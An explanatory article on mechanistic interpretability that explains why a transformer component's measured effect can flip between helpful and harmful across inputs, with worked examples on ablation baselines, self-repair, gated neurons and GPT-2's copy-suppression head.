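# Model components whose helpful or harmful role reverses with the input

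## How a component's help or harm is measured

Researchers often test a component of a language model by switching it off and seeing how the output changes. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, did this to an attention head in Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, using prompts that gave a false capital for a country. Switching the head off raised the model's probability of repeating the false claim by 0.13 on average when the prompt stated it in a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph supported the claim.

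So the head worked against the false answer in one setting and in favour of it in the other. This complicates mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Papers in the field often assign a role to part of a model, such as copying names for a head or implementing refusal for a feature. Engineers may then delete or boost the part because of that role, sometimes to make a model safer. If the part helps on some inputs and harms on others, the change will have the opposite of its intended effect on some of them.

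### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use heavily for this kind of work, the vector has 768 entries. It starts out representing the token alone, and then, layer by layer, the model's components read it, compute something and add their own vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, since any later component can read what an earlier one adds.

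Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, gathers information mostly from the heavily weighted ones, and adds the mixture at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

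Researchers also work with units that are not built into the architecture. A direction is a fixed vector of the same length as the stream. If a model represents positive sentiment along some direction, for example, how far the stream points that way measures how positive the text is so far. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-2 dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a stream of 768 numbers, and removes a feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream at every token.

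After the last layer, the model converts the final total into one score for every possible next token. This score is the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, apart from a rescaling step discussed below. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in full; in short form it is

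logit of token *w* = Σ over components *c* of (vector added by *c*) · (readout vector of *w*)

Each term can be positive or negative, and many are negative. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the terms in eighteen models and found that the total push away from the predicted token was typically about seven times the net push left after the terms cancelled. It is therefore not unusual for a component to oppose the model's own answer on some prompt. The claim that a single component supports an output on one prompt and opposes the same output on the next is more unusual and needs careful measurement.

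### The effect of one component on one input

Pick a number to judge the output by, such as the probability of a given answer, and call it the output measure *m*. The effect of component *c* on input *x* is then

effect(*c*, *x*) = *m*(*x*, model intact) − *m*(*x*, *c* removed)

A component has a positive effect if removing it weakens the measured output, and a negative effect if removing it strengthens the output. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed one SAE feature, and the probability rose to 0.403. The feature's effect on this prompt is 0.349 − 0.403 = −0.054, which means it made the correct answer less likely.

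A statistical method had selected that feature and 38 others as relevant to the task, but it ranked a different feature first, and removing that one barely changed anything. Guo and colleagues chose this prompt after the fact as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. They fitted simple linear predictors to how features vary with the output over ordinary text, and these got the sign of a removal effect right in only 17–35% of cases. This is partly because a predictor that uses only the last token predicts no change from a feature that never fires there. Estimates from the model's own gradients got the sign right in 91–97% of cases. Determining the sign requires an intervention, or at least a gradient that approximates one, because knowing when a component is active is not enough.

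The sign of a reported effect depends on the order of subtraction and on the metric. Li and colleagues report the value after removal minus the value before, so their +0.13 and −0.17 become effects of −0.13 and +0.17 under the formula above. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, subtract in the same order but usually measure loss, which rises when the model does worse, so a positive number in their paper still means that the component was helping. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports the drop in a benchmark score, which needs no conversion, and notes that the sign must change if a loss is used instead. All effects from here on follow the intact-minus-removed order.

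### What goes in the gap

To remove a component, the experimenter has to replace its output vector with something else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the common options. Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on some other prompt, such as one with a different right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning in the model, but in most situations they prefer a well-chosen second prompt to either.

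The choice of ablation method can change the sign of a component's measured effect. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of the right answer on average but only 1 on a particular prompt, and nothing later in the model reacts to its output. Its effect on that prompt is 1 − 0 = +1 under zero ablation and 1 − 3 = −2 under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the component is helpful compared with no output but harmful compared with its average output.

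How often the choice of ablation method matters in practice seems to depend on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero ablation and mean ablation on tests of grammar. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the first five are very close to zero, so both methods replace an activation with nearly the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero. Unfortunately, researchers did much of the classic work on single heads in GPT-2.

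Mean ablation has problems too. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, removing five heads that the study had linked to reasoning cut a small model's score on competition maths from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five ordinary heads. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means. A reversal that appears under both baselines is much more convincing than one that appears under zeros alone.

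### Direct effect and total effect

A component can also affect a token's logit directly or through later components. Its direct effect is its own term in the logit sum, the dot product of the vector it adds and the token's readout vector. Computing this doesn't require removing the component. An ablation measures the total effect, because every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. The total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which can have opposite signs.

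In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the model make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In real models, the amount of self-repair varied a lot between tokens, even for a single head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. On such a token, the head has a positive direct effect and a negative total effect.

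Part of the gap between a component's direct and total effects does not come from later components. Just before the readout, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a vector tends to shrink the stream, so everything left in it gets scaled up. In a made-up example, the right token has a logit of 20, a head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head scales up the remainder by 4%. The new logit is 19.5 × 1.04 = 20.28, so the head's total effect is −0.28 even though its direct effect was +0.5. Rushing and Nanda observed this pattern in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M under zero ablation, where only the rescaling could have compensated. They advise avoiding zero ablation, or else holding the rescaling fixed while ablating.

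### The output measure

The same made-up head opposes the right answer when judged by the raw logit, but supports it when judged by the logit difference, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. If the best wrong answer has a logit of 15 and the head contributes nothing to it, the rescaling after the head's removal lifts that logit to 15.6. The lead was 5 before the removal and is 20.28 − 15.6 = 4.68 after it, so the head's effect on the logit difference is +0.32.

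Even without rescaling, a component can raise the logit of the correct answer while lowering the difference between the correct and wrong answers' logits. The standard test case is a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary" (a task called indirect object identification). A head that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to the logit of "John" raises the logit of "Mary" but lowers the difference. The model becomes more likely to output one of the two names, but less likely to choose "Mary" over "John".

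Probability can miss a harmful component when the right answer is already improbable. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered sentences so that GPT-2 small no longer favoured the right answer, "Mary". They then restored one head at a time to its original output and measured how far the logit difference and the probability of "Mary" recovered. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head), were already known to hurt performance on this task. The logit difference identified both, but probability missed 11.10. "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 on the altered sentences, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for counting as harmful was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022.

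Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. The logit difference can still mislead, because any intervention that only damages the model tends to bring the model's scores for different answers closer together, which looks like an improvement if the model was confident in the wrong answer.

### Reversals and their lookalikes

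Given all this, at least four different findings could lead someone to say that a component "sometimes hurts".

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are harmful throughout, at least on the name task. Their average effect on the right answer is negative by several measures. Because this effect stays negative, it is not a reversal.

The Gemma head is a candidate for effect reversal, where a component's effect on the same output measure is positive on some inputs and negative on others. On both kinds of prompt, the effect was measured by removing the head and recording the change in the probability of the prompt's false answer. The probability of the true answer moved the opposite way each time (down 0.08 and up 0.09 on removal), so the reversal appears whichever answer is measured. Of the four heads that Li and colleagues ranked highest on single-sentence claims, two reversed on coherent paragraphs and two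 did not. Heads picked for their large effects on one kind of prompt should look weaker on another, but it's hard to see how that alone would turn an effect of −0.13 into one of +0.17. These effects are averages for each kind of prompt, and they come from removal under a single baseline. Their signs deserve more trust than their sizes, because probabilities exaggerate some changes and shrink others. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

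In a value reversal, by contrast, the component always has the same effect on the output, but that effect helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Li and colleagues tested models in one setting where the prompt is misleading and the model's memory is right, and another where the prompt is right and the memory is out of date. A head that raises the prompt's answer by the same amount every time would do harm in the first setting and good in the second.

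Value reversal is easy to mistake for effect reversal because many papers use "the right answer" as their output measure. On that measure, the imaginary head's effect changes sign between the two settings, but if the experimenter measures "the answer given in the prompt" instead, the effect is positive in both. An experimenter can therefore tell the two kinds of reversal apart by defining the output without mentioning correctness and checking whether the sign still flips. If the sign stays the same, researchers only need to work out when the effect is helpful, but if it flips, they must first work out what determines the effect's direction.

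Finally, the sign of a component's effect may change only because the method did. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small helps with the name task by detecting that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda tested it with two kinds of corruption, using the same prompts and model. When they swapped one name for another, nothing suggested that the head was harmful. When they added random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name, the head appeared harmful. They tentatively explain that the noise affects the earliest layers most, and head 0.10 is in the first layer, so its normal attention pattern largely vanished. The change in sign is an effect of the noise and isn't evidence that the head has a second role.

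### What an average hides

Most published effects are averages over a set of prompts. Suppose a component has an effect of +2 on 60 prompts out of 100 and −2 on the other 40. The mean effect is (120 − 80) / 100 = +0.4. The average size, ignoring signs, is 2. Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio that compares the two, and which they found to be often well above zero in real models:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects| = 1 − 40 / 200 = 0.8

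A ratio of 0 means that all the effects share a sign, and a ratio of 1 means that they cancel completely.

Deleting the component would worsen performance by 2 on 60 of the 100 prompts and improve it by 2 on the other 40. Yet its mean effect is only +0.4, which suggests a weak helper whose deletion would matter little. That description would be accurate for a component with an effect of +0.4 on every prompt, which has the same mean but a cancellation ratio of 0. The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. With 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second, it becomes −0.4, and the component appears weakly harmful although the model has not changed.

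Reporting the average size of the effect instead would show that the component matters, but not whether it helps or harms. Kramár and colleagues, who aim to find important components quickly, explicitly set the sign aside. The cancellation ratio does indicate that positive and negative effects are cancelling, but not whether the 40 prompts have anything in common. If they do, as the coherent paragraphs did for the Gemma head, the sign can be predicted from the kind of input. Otherwise the component may just be noisy, and the scatter that Rushing and Nanda saw from token to token suggests that many components are.

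## Why one component can push in opposite directions

Whether anyone can predict the sign of a component's effect depends on what makes the sign change. One approximate formula covers most of the possible causes. Suppose an experimenter replaces the vector *v* that a component writes with another vector *v₀* (all zeros, under zero ablation). If the change is small, then

effect ≈ (*v* − *v₀*) · *g*

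Here *g* is the gradient of the output measure. For each entry of the residual stream, it gives how fast the measure rises as that entry rises. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues explain that it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of prompts, so it takes far less compute than removing the components one at a time.

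Under zero ablation, a component that writes (2, 1) where the gradient is (1, −1) has an effect of 2 − 1 = +1. The effect becomes −1 if the component writes (1, 2) instead, or if the gradient changes to (−1, 1). The gradient depends on the later layers and on the output measure. So the sign can flip because the component writes a different vector, because later layers respond differently to the same vector, or because the target has changed.

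A component's role reverses most simply when the target changes, as in a value reversal. When the right and wrong answers swap, every entry of the gradient changes sign. In copy suppression, for example, a head lowers the probability of whatever token the model is about to predict, which helps when the prediction is wrong and hurts when it is right.

### When the gradient gives the wrong sign

The formula assumes that the output measure changes linearly with the component's output. Suppose instead that *m* = 3*z* − 2*z*², where *z* is 1 with the component intact and 0 with it removed. The component's true effect is 1 − 0 = +1, but the slope at *z* = 1 is −1, so the formula predicts −1.

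Zhang and Wang (2026) correct for this in *When Attribution Patching Lies* by adding the second-order term, which measures curvature. They also divide the size of that term by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score. They warn that when the score is around 1, the curvature can change the estimate's size or even its sign, and the toy example has a score of 2.

In real models, the estimates are often far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). For the five most important components in each of fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found average errors ranging from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The signs of the estimates may be more reliable than their sizes, since gradients rarely gave the wrong sign in Guo and colleagues' tests on SAE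 features.

Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Looking at the component alone is therefore a poor way to tell whether the gradient is reliable.

### What an attention head carries

An attention head's weights are the same on every prompt, but its output is not:

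head output = *W* · Σ over tokens *t* of (attention to *t*) · (vector at *t*)

The matrix *W* is fixed. Suppose it copies names, so that full attention to "Mary" adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and full attention to "John" adds 2 to the logit of "John". If the head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary" and 20% on "John", it raises Mary's lead over John by 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. If the percentages are swapped, it lowers the lead by 1.2. The head copies names in both cases, so knowing that it does so isn't enough to tell whether it will raise or lower the lead.

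The sign of a component's effect can also change while the attention stays the same, because earlier layers may have written different information at the same token. Attention weights are still a sensible first place to look for an explanation, because they are easy to read for any prompt.

### Neurons that write in both directions

In GPT-2, a neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so the neuron either adds its output vector or does almost nothing. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use gated neurons, which are different. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula

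activation = Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*)

where *x* is the rescaled residual stream and *w*_gate and *w*_in are two vectors that the neuron compares it with. Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. (Gemma uses a similar function.) The second factor can have either sign. With a gate value of 3, Swish gives 2.86, so the activation is +5.7 if the second factor is +2 and −5.7 if it is −2. In the latter case, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream.

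Gerstner and Schütze describe an idealised neuron whose gate and output vectors both represent "review" as the next word, while *w*_in detects whether a verb is expected. When "review" is already a candidate, the neuron makes it more likely if a verb is expected and less likely if not. A slightly negative gate value also reverses the direction, but only weakly. For example, Swish turns a gate value of −1 into −0.27, and multiplying this by a value of +2 from *w*_in gives an activation of −0.54.

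Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found strong negative activations about as common as strong positive ones. Strong positive activations occur when the stream points along *w*_in + *w*_gate, and strong negative ones when it points along *w*_gate − *w*_in. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the two signs respond to different things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reached +2.76 on code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". Its positive activations promote words like "negative" and "positive", so on the second text it suppresses those words.

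Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. This split also seems right for measuring effects, because each half can write in only one direction, while an average over the whole neuron mixes two groups of inputs that have little to do with each other.

### Interactions with the rest of the model

Later layers can also respond differently to the same vector. Consider an output measure that depends on two components, each either on (1) or off (0):

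*m* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 3·*z*₁·*z*₂

Switching *z*₁ on raises *m* from 0 to 1 when *z*₂ is off, but lowers it from 1 to −1 when *z*₂ is on. The slope of *m* with respect to *z*₁ is 1 − 3·*z*₂, so turning *z*₂ on changes it from +1 to −2, even though *z*₁ itself does the same thing in both cases. Transformers contain many products that could behave this way, since gated neurons multiply two values read from the residual stream and attention heads multiply attention weights by value vectors.

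*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for activation patching, which is resample ablation with a chosen second prompt. In the usual version, everything except the component runs on the original prompt. If both components are on for the original prompt and off for the other, the usual version gives *z*₁ an effect of −2. Running everything on the other prompt and restoring only *z*₁ gives +1. The difference, −3, is the interaction.

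The interaction is provably zero if the later layers are affine, that is, if they compute a weighted sum plus a constant. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much the component and the rest of the model each change between the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, the two versions of patching ranked attention heads almost identically on a grammar task where the prompts differ by a single word (rank correlation 0.996). On the name task, with replacement prompts in which no name repeats, the correlation was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

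The interaction can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect in a real model. Of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 26 form the known circuit for the name task. The other 118 heads had a combined effect of +1.44 on the logit difference when that circuit was intact and −1.08 when it was ablated. This reversal came from changing the model rather than the prompt, but a prompt that leaves the circuit inactive might do something similar.

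Patching one head at a time would miss this. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching a single site cannot, in general, show whether a head's effect stays the same when another head changes, and recommends running the missing interventions directly. Some standard test models wouldn't reveal it either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs to benchmark circuit-finding methods, and found no measurable interactions in 99 of them.

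### Compensation after a removal

Self-repair is also an interaction between a component and later ones. Suppose a head adds *h* to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting *k*·*h* from that logit. The head's direct effect is *h*, but its total effect is (1 − *k*)·*h*. These effects have opposite signs whenever *k* is above 1. For example, if *h* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.4, the total effect is −0.2.

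On average, *k* appears to be below 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compared each layer's direct effect with the compensation that followed its removal, and found a slope below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth. Compensation therefore usually shrinks an effect without reversing it. Rushing and Nanda did find overcorrection, but on individual tokens, and for some heads they saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the result of ablation. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final rescaling. They also found small sets of neurons that write against the output of earlier components, though the neurons varied from prompt to prompt. Such neurons fit Gerstner and Schütze's finding, across twelve models, that neurons in later layers tend to remove the directions they detect, while those in early-middle layers tend to strengthen them.

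In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) conclude that paths through a network, rather than individual units, help or oppose an output. In their toy network, which computes *a* + *b* − *a*·*b*, one unit lowers the output directly and raises it through an intermediate unit. On some inputs these effects cancel, so the unit looks unimportant even though it is active.

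Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it has one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then set the core to different strengths λ. At λ = +1 it has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. For most of the later units they tested, the effect on the verdict followed a straight line:

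effect = own + γ·λ

A unit with own = +0.5 and γ = −2 has an effect of −1.5 when the core is normal, +0.5 at the halfway point and +2.5 when the core has its opposite value. On this account, the unit always opposes the core, and the apparent repair is that opposition weakening as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the effects at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

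This is good evidence that the later units don't switch on in response to damage, at least on this task. But the task is narrow, with the answer at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. Seven heads on the GPT-2 name task also followed the law. The final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but swapping in a value from a matched prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way deleting a component does.

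An effect that is linear in λ doesn't necessarily change sign. It reaches zero at λ = −own/γ, which lies between −1 and +1 only if |γ| is at least |own|. Because λ is defined as +1 on any unmodified prompt, the sign changes that Ahmad and colleagues observed all came from interventions.

Tests on an intact model can miss components like these. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over the name task when the three main heads are removed. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored 0.60 at separating the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

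### Why a sparse autoencoder feature is a special case

A standard SAE feature has fewer ways to reverse. It writes its activation *z* times a fixed decoder vector *d*, and *z* is never negative, so the feature either adds *d* to the stream or adds nothing. Under zero ablation, its effect is roughly

effect ≈ *z* · (*d* · *g*)

and the sign depends only on *d* · *g*. If the effect is positive on one prompt and negative on another, the cause must be the later layers or the target. Guo and colleagues' feature that made "Turkish" less likely, for instance, could help with a right answer elsewhere only for one of those reasons.

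For a feature in the last layer, only the final rescaling comes between the feature and the readout. The feature's direct effect on the lead of "Mary" over "John" is the dot product of *d* with the difference between two fixed readout vectors, multiplied by a positive number. The effect therefore has the same sign on every prompt where the feature is active.

The argument depends on the baseline, because under mean ablation the sign also flips on any prompt where the feature is less active than average.

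Gated neurons and learned features are closely related. A transcoder is a dictionary like an SAE, except that it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski matched transcoder features to individual neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Most matched neurons had only a few features, with a median of two, typically one for each sign of the neuron's activation. The transcoder had separated the neuron's two directions without being explicitly trained to do so.

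### Whether feature effects add up

If later layers can flip the sign of a feature's effect, the strength of the interactions between features matters. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) takes the 16 most active SAE features on each prompt and removes 384 different subsets of them. It fits an additive model, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount to the output, on 256 of the subsets and tests it on the rest. The main result it reports is the share of variation that the additive model fails to explain. This share would be 0 if the later layers were affine. For the toy formula *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 3·*z*₁·*z*₂, with all four on/off combinations equally likely, it is 0.82.

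The measured unexplained shares were mostly much lower. The typical share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. It was about 0.02 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Over the 18 main comparisons, the additive model ranked unseen subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996. The low unexplained shares are partly due to the SAE. When Ma and colleagues described the same activations with randomly rotated directions, the share in the Mistral example rose to 0.12.

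Additivity was a less accurate approximation for steering. For combinations of several SAE steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the additive model's rank correlation was only 0.587. Adding pair terms raised it to 0.779.

The effects of the strongest features on a prompt mostly add up, so these features are unlikely to flip each other's signs. A weak feature could still flip without adding much to the unexplained share. More importantly, Ma and colleagues fitted a separate model for each prompt and held everything outside the 16 features constant. A feature's effect could be additive on each of two prompts but positive on one and negative on the other, because the rest of the stream differs between them and this changes the gradient.

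### How training can give one head two jobs

These mechanisms explain how a role can reverse, but not why a model would learn such a component. Li and colleagues partly explain this for attention heads like the one in Gemma that opposed a false capital on some prompts and supported it on others. They analyse a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, which has to learn two tasks.

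In the memory task, each sequence has a subject token (standing for something like "China, capital") among filler tokens, and ends with a query token *q*. The right answer is the stored one, "Beijing". In the context task, the sequence also ends with *q*, but *q* appears earlier too, followed by a filler token *b*. The right answer is *b*.

Li and colleagues write down weights that solve both. The first head marks every position with the token that came before it. The second head gives a matching score of *C*₁ to the position just after the earlier *q*, and *C*₂ to a subject token. It then turns a filler token into a prediction of that same token, with strength *C*₃, and a subject into its stored answer, with strength *C*₄. This works well until a prompt of *T* tokens contains both an earlier *q* and a subject. The second head then splits its attention, and the logits are

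context answer: *C*₃·exp(*C*₁) / (exp(*C*₁) + exp(*C*₂) + *T* − 2)

memory answer: *C*₄·exp(*C*₂) / (exp(*C*₁) + exp(*C*₂) + *T* − 2)

The memory answer gets the larger logit if *C*₄·exp(*C*₂) is larger than *C*₃·exp(*C*₁). For example, let *T* = 10, *C*₁ = 3 and *C*₃ = *C*₄ = 10. For a fact with *C*₂ = 2, the context answer gets a logit of 5.7 and the memory answer 2.1, so the head's effect on the memory answer's lead is −3.6. For a fact with *C*₂ = 4, the logits are 2.4 and 6.6, and the effect is +4.2, so an effect reversal can occur within a single kind of prompt. Li and colleagues expect the coefficients to vary between samples, and cite earlier evidence that models give the memorised answer more often for facts that are common in their training data.

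The heads in the tiny model also interact. Without the first head, no position is marked as following *q*, so the second head can only attend to subjects. In the example with *C*₂ = 2, the logits become 0.6 for the context answer and 4.5 for the memory answer, and the second head's effect on the memory answer's lead changes from −3.6 to +3.9. If an experimenter tries to delete both "context heads" and starts with the first, the second will be acting as a memory head when it is deleted.

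Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training, starting from zero, can produce the second head's weights in two steps of gradient descent. In the first step, the head spreads its attention evenly, and its output weights pick up both kinds of association because the update adds examples from both tasks. In the second, attention shifts towards the positions that now best predict the answer, which are the subjects in one task and the tokens after *q* in the other.

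The proof makes the strong assumptions that the first head already works perfectly, all embeddings are exactly orthogonal, attention is linear (without the usual softmax), and each filler token is the answer to exactly one context example. It also seems to have a gap. It gives every token an initial attention weight of 1/*T*, which is what softmax would produce. But under the linear formula that Li and colleagues state, weights of zero produce zero attention, so neither set of weights would receive a gradient and training would never start. It is safer to read the argument as a sketch of what happens when attention starts out even.

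The larger problem is that the tiny model has only one head that could do either task, and both tasks end with the same token, so that head must do both or the model will fail at one. Real models have hundreds of heads and could use different heads for each task, so only experiments can show how often a single head does both.

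## Case studies of single heads and small circuits

Researchers have analyzed a few attention heads in enough detail to explain why they help on some prompts and hurt on others. Much of this work uses GPT-2 and a single task, indirect object identification, the name task from the earlier sections. In the example there, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, and the model should continue with "Mary".

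### Heads that lower the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

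To find the heads that directly affect the model's output, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while holding the other heads' outputs fixed. Replacing any of the three name movers reduced Mary's lead over John, while replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, as name movers do, but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. To check this behavior, they simulated full attention to a name and flipped the sign of the head's output. The name then appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. In the isolated circuit, with 11.10 already removed, removing 10.7 raised the average lead from 3.13 to 4.07, so the effect of 10.7 there was −0.94.

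Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces these heads because they hedge the model's predictions, since the training loss is very high when a model is confidently wrong. They also found that the heads made the correct next token less likely on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the behaviour was not specific to names.

The label "negative name mover" is easy to misread because it doesn't specify which name the head makes less likely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 calls head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" that makes the repeated name less likely. That would make the head helpful, but Wang and colleagues measured the opposite.

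### Copy suppression

A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

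The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues simulated full attention to each token in the vocabulary, and in 84.7% of cases the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. They then simulated a position that was predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary the head's attention score was highest for that token. This second test used idealised inputs, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture how the head attends on real text.

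To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they built a stripped-down version of it. This version can read only from the 5% of context tokens that the model already predicts most strongly, and it can only lower the logit of the token it reads from. An average replaces the rest of the head's output. They compared the model's output probabilities in the two cases with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

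share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head) / (divergence with the head removed)

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's total direct effect on the output over a large sample of web text. This does not mean that the head suppresses copying on 76.9% of prompts. Restricting only where the head could read preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part seems to lie in what the head writes.

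### One rule, two signs

This rule makes copy suppression a value reversal. Here is how it works with made-up numbers, where the head always takes 1 off the logit of the copied token:

| Prompt | Copied token | Right answer's lead without the head | Lead with the head | Effect on the copied token | Effect on the right answer's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" (wrong) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |
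| The name task | "Mary" (right) | +4 | +3 | −1 | −1 |

The sign flips in the last column but not in the one before it, whose measure does not depend on which answer is correct. The stripped-down head could only lower tokens' scores, yet it reproduced about three quarters of the effect, which is good evidence that the real head works this way. The remaining quarter could include other mechanisms.

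The evidence that the head helps is fairly direct. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the completions where the head did most to reduce the loss, and 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. In one, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely, which favours the correct "passwords". The head also reduces the model's loss over the whole training distribution. The evidence of harm comes mainly from narrow tasks like the name task, where the suppression is too weak to change the model's top choice.

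Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small picked the wrong name 23% of the time after they added a second mention of the right one, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. If copy suppression also holds on these prompts, head 10.7 should help whenever the model is about to answer "John", the wrong name. They left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to later work.

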